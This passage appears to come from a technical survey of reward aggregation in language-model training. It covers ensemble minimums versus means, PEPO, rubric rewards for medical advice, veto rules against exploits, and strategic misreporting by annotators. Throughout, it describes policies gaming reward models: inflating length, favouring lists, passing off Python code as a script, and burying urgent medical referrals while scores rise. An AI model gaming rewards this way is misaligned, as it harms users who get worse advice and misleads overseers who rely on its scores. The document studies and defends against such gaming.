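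*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found less support for using the minimum. Its reward-model ensembles also helped, especially when each member came from a separate pretraining run. On summaries of Reddit posts, picking the best of many candidates by the mean score of five such models beat the original policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. The minimum did worse overall than the mean and the median, though the differences were small and the minimum did slightly better than the mean with the smaller reward models on one task.

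The two results are compatible because the mean works better against many small errors and the minimum works better against a rare large one. If five scorers have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation, the mean of their scores has 0.45 times that standard deviation and the minimum has 0.67 times. But if four scorers correctly give an answer 0.3 and the fifth gives it 5, the mean is 1.24 and the minimum is still 0.3. Coste and colleagues searched through thousands of answers, where rare large errors turn up, while Eisenstein and colleagues searched through at most 64. This difference may account for much of the disagreement.

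Neither rule helps when all the scorers share an error. Eisenstein and colleagues found several cases:

- Training for helpfulness raised the share of answers with a list format to about 50%, from roughly 8% in the human preference data.
- Training for good summaries doubled their length.
- Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and stripped out the numbers.

Policies have been shown to exploit the mean score of a reward-model ensemble, and the minimum would have done no better in those cases, because every member rated the outputs highly. Reward models trained on similar data tend to make the same errors once the policy has moved far from that data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, with averaging, independent errors disappear as the ensemble grows and the policy converges to the one that the shared bias favours.

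All of these reward models had three billion parameters or fewer, and the experiments are history by now. A current descendant is PEPO, which Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) present in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers. PEPO splits the pairs into separate subsets, trains one policy on each, and combines them by

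$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \min_\ell \; \pi_\ell(y \mid x)\, e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)},$$

where $\zeta_\ell(x)$ corrects for the arbitrary constant in each policy's implied reward. (Eisenstein and colleagues had to make a similar correction to their reward models.) Leaving out the correction, suppose one policy gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The minimums are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, so the combined policy writes the second answer 60% of the time, although neither policy ranks it first.

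Under DPO, the win rate against the original model rose for a few passes over the data and then fell, while under PEPO it rose and levelled off. At its best, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons on a Llama model, against 70.7% for the better of two other methods designed to prevent overoptimisation. On a Mistral model, the figures were 87.2% and 82.8%.

The theorem behind PEPO explains only part of this. It covers only problems with a finite list of prompts and answers, and for 1,000 of each it requires 84 policies at 95% confidence. The experiments used two or three, and adding more worsened the results on two of the models because each policy then had less data. Training the policies on separate data makes their labelling errors independent, but it does not remove biases that come from their shared base model or that all the annotators have.

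### A sum of criteria that made medical answers worse

Terms such as safety and honesty estimate different things, so a developer who doubts the safety scorer needs a second safety scorer, not an honesty scorer. Taking the minimum can still stop the policy from offsetting a failure on one term with easy points on another. The best evidence on this comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026), a study of medical advice.

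The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with GRPO, using rubrics that typically had 20 to 30 criteria. They then measured the model's coverage and appropriateness. *Coverage* is its score on checklists written for each test question, the same kind of measure that training optimised. *Appropriateness* is its score on physician-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. A language model graded both, and its grades matched physicians' grades almost as well as physicians' grades matched one another.

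When the reward was a weighted sum of the criteria, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the two standards physicians had set for that message. One standard was that a long answer should not hide the advice to see a doctor.

The researchers could see the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Mentioning a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9, no more than the change from a harmless paraphrase. A policy could therefore omit the key advice, name an extra item and still get a higher reward.

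They next sorted the same criteria, without rewording them, into two to five groups per question. A group counted only if all its criteria held. This rule takes the minimum within each group and a weighted sum across groups. Their full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, for example that delaying urgent care voids the group. The table gives averages over three training runs.

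| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| (Untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark out of 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, no failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric, partial credit for groups | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric, a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
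| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |

Grouping alone recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Answers 42% shorter were hardly any better, so length did not cause the loss. Raising the weight on critical criteria didn't help either. A strong penalty for drifting from the original model brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage reached only 28.4, so the model had learned very little. Fine-tuning on example answers from the same rubric collection, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3, which rules out the data as the cause.

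This is strong evidence against scoring criteria separately and adding up the scores, but weaker evidence for taking the minimum. A single overall mark and partial credit both do as well as ProRubric without requiring every criterion in a group to be met. The researchers accept this and do not claim that the all-or-nothing rule is better than the alternatives.

The variant with a single group is the closest to pure maximin, because one failure voids the whole reward. In line with the earlier calculations for pass/fail terms, 63 to 66% of its sets of eight sampled answers had identical rewards and so gave no training signal. Coverage was 1.5 points lower than with several groups, but appropriateness was the same.

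ProRubric remains 17 points below the untrained model. The researchers attribute this to the way it still adds its groups' scores together, so material that satisfies one group can make up for failing another. ProRubric's answers average 9,800 characters, against 3,000 for the untrained model. But the single-group variant, which has no group scores to add, wrote answers of 9,600 characters and scored no higher, so compensation between groups can't be the whole explanation. A lenient judge is probably part of it. When the stricter evaluation judge failed an answer on one of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed it about 45% of the time after the policy was trained on the weighted sum, up from 27.5% before training.

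The basic result held for a model twice as large, whose appropriateness score fell from 62.5 before training to 29.5 after training on the sum, but only to 45.8 with ProRubric. On a general measure of appropriateness, training on the sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in creative and other writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered little of the loss, and ProRubric's rewritten descriptions recovered more.

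Blind comparisons without a rubric also gave mixed results. Two judges preferred the untrained medical model to the one trained on the sum, in 66% and 94% of the pairs they could decide. When the untrained model was compared with ProRubric, one judge preferred the untrained model in 33% of pairs and the other in 80%.

### Compensation or missing criteria?

Mahmoud and colleagues had seen the same reversal and attributed it to the content of the rubrics. Even with the strong judge, their panel preferred the trained medical model on 86% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85) and much less concise (−2.91).

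In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% checked for errors or unwanted content. Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. No aggregation rule can penalise a fault that none of the terms measures. However, they describe their evidence as correlational and did not retrain the model on a better rubric.

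*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes a similar test. The researchers added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking.

| | Without the criterion | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the criterion helped the weighted sum almost as much as grouping did (34.2 against 34.9), and doing both worked better than either alone, so both explanations seem to be right. The test somewhat favors the missing-criterion explanation, because the new criterion rewards nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria used to measure success.

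Mahmoud and colleagues also found that the most common mistake their training judges made, at 33% of some 53,000 wrongly credited criteria, was to pass a criterion with several parts when one part was missing. This is a particular problem for grouped criteria, because grouping turns every criterion into part of a larger one and leaves the judge to check that they all hold. A developer could instead have the judge mark each criterion separately and take the minimum in code, but then the chance of wrongly failing a good answer grows with the size of the group. If the judge wrongly fails 3% of satisfied criteria, independently, a perfect answer will fail a group of eight 22% of the time.

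The training reward keeps rising while the policy games a term, so it can't be used to detect the gaming. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check in which the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers to unfamiliar prompts every 20 updates. The developer then tracks the share of criteria that only the training judge accepts. Under maximin, this check is worth running on each term separately, because gaming would appear as a jump in the lowest term that the stronger judge doesn't confirm.

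Mahmoud and colleagues offer a check that needs no second judge. They sample answers from the model with the rubric in its instructions, then measure how much less probable those answers would be without the rubric. This gap narrowed as long as the model was really improving. Under weak judges, it stopped narrowing at about the point where the panel's scores peaked.

### Vetoes on known exploits

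Once a developer has identified an exploit, a veto can make it worthless. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, automate the whole process. During training, a judge compares the model's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If the high score came from a loophole, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a new one that forbids the trick, and any answer that breaks such a rule gets a reward of zero:

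$$r_{\text{veto}}(y) = r(y) \prod_{k \in \text{forbidden}} s_k(y),$$

where $s_k(y)$ is 0 if $y$ uses forbidden trick $k$ and 1 otherwise. In one case a user asked for a sports broadcast script. The rubric asked only whether the output was a script, and the model had earned the point with Python code. The new rule required a broadcast script.

When Li and colleagues put the same rules into an ordinary average instead, the model could make up for a violation by scoring well elsewhere, and it did worse on all three benchmarks. On InfoBench, which tests instruction following, it scored 80.8 rather than 82.9.

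How well a veto works depends on how accurately the judge detects exploits. With reference answers, human reviewers agreed with 99% of the judge's decisions about exploits. Without reference answers, they agreed with 67%, and the trained model scored 77.4 on InfoBench, below the 81.2 achieved with a fixed rubric and no vetoes. False alarms also add up, so ten independent vetoes that each wrongly reject 2% of good answers would together reject 18% of them.

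*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder veto. Its image models learned to score well on a model of human preferences through tricks such as making pictures photorealistic when they should have been cartoons. When a detector finds such a trick, the preference advantage $z$ becomes $\min(z, 0)$; otherwise it is unchanged. The policy gets no bonus for avoiding the trick, so its only gain from satisfying the detector is escaping the veto.

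The drawback of this mildness is that zero is the batch average. An image that scored +1.5 by cheating drops to 0, which is still higher than an honest image at −0.5. If many honest images are below average, the policy can still benefit from cheating.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, apply the same idea to ordinary failures. They label each criterion essential or additional. The reward is zero if the output fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more, so good marks on the additional criteria can't offset a critical failure.

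They also rescale each criterion's scores within the group of sampled outputs. If every output were unsafe, with scores of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14, stretching these to fill the range from 0 to 1 would give the last one a perfect safety score. Their formula prevents this by capping such a group at 0.5, so the scores become 0, 0.25 and 0.5. But a score of 0.5 counts as partly meeting the criterion, so the best of the three unsafe outputs can still pass the gate and earn a reward.

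### Strategic reporting

The scoring errors discussed so far were accidental, but when the terms represent people, as in MaxMin-RLHF, some of those people may deliberately misreport their preferences.

Suppose a model can answer each prompt in a way that suits either group 1 or group 2. A group's score is the share of prompts answered its way, so the two scores add up to 1. Group 2 reports honestly. The table shows group 1's share, with the Nash product's zero points fixed at 0.

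| Group 1 reports | Maximin | Nash product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its true scores | 50% | 50% | any share |
| Half of every score | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| Double every score | 33% | 50% | 100% |
| Every score lowered by 0.4 | 70% | 70% | any share |

A party benefits under maximin by seeming dissatisfied, and under a sum by exaggerating how much it cares. Multiplying a party's scores by a positive constant doesn't change which outcome maximizes the Nash product, but adding or subtracting a constant can. Lowering all of its scores by 0.4 has the same effect as claiming a disagreement point of 0.4 instead of 0, like a bargainer claiming to have a better offer elsewhere.

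The effects cancel if both groups lower their scores by 0.4. But if both claim a disagreement point of 0.6, no policy gives both groups more than 0.6, so the Nash product rule has no policy to select.

Fair-division websites limit exaggeration by giving everyone the same number of points to spread over the items. This blocks the misreports listed in the table but not others. Suppose Ann values a sofa at 60 points and a table at 40, and Ben values them at 70 and 30. The Nash product is higher when Ann gets the table (40 × 70 = 2,800) than when she gets the sofa (60 × 30 = 1,800). If she claims to value them at 90 and 10, the products become 700 and 2,700, and she gets the sofa. The same lie works under maximin, because it lowers the minimum from 40 to 10 if she gets the table and leaves it at 30 if she gets the sofa.

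In language-model training, annotators usually compare pairs of answers and never state a level of satisfaction, but they can still influence the level that the reward model infers. If a group prefers one answer to another by a true score difference of 2, its members choose the better answer 88% of the time. If they answer half of the comparisons at random, whether deliberately or through carelessness, that figure drops to 69%, and the reward model infers a difference of only 0.8. Measured from a common starting point, everything the policy does for this group then seems to help it less than half as much, so maximin gives the group more of the training.

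One defence is to use a statistic that a single report can't move far. If three people report 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and the first changes their report to −10, the median stays at 0.5 but the minimum falls from 0.2 to −10. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) build on the median in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They also prove that with $k$ participants, a method that never rewards lying can do $k$ times worse than the best policy. Another drawback is that a median protects the majority's view, while a developer who chose maximin wanted to protect the minority's.

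When separate teams maintain the scorers for terms such as helpfulness and safety, a team may have an interest in making its scorer stricter, because under maximin this can get its term a larger share of the training. Nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the scorer is strict or the model is bad. Comparing the scorer's marks with those of people outside the team on a fixed set of answers would show the difference.
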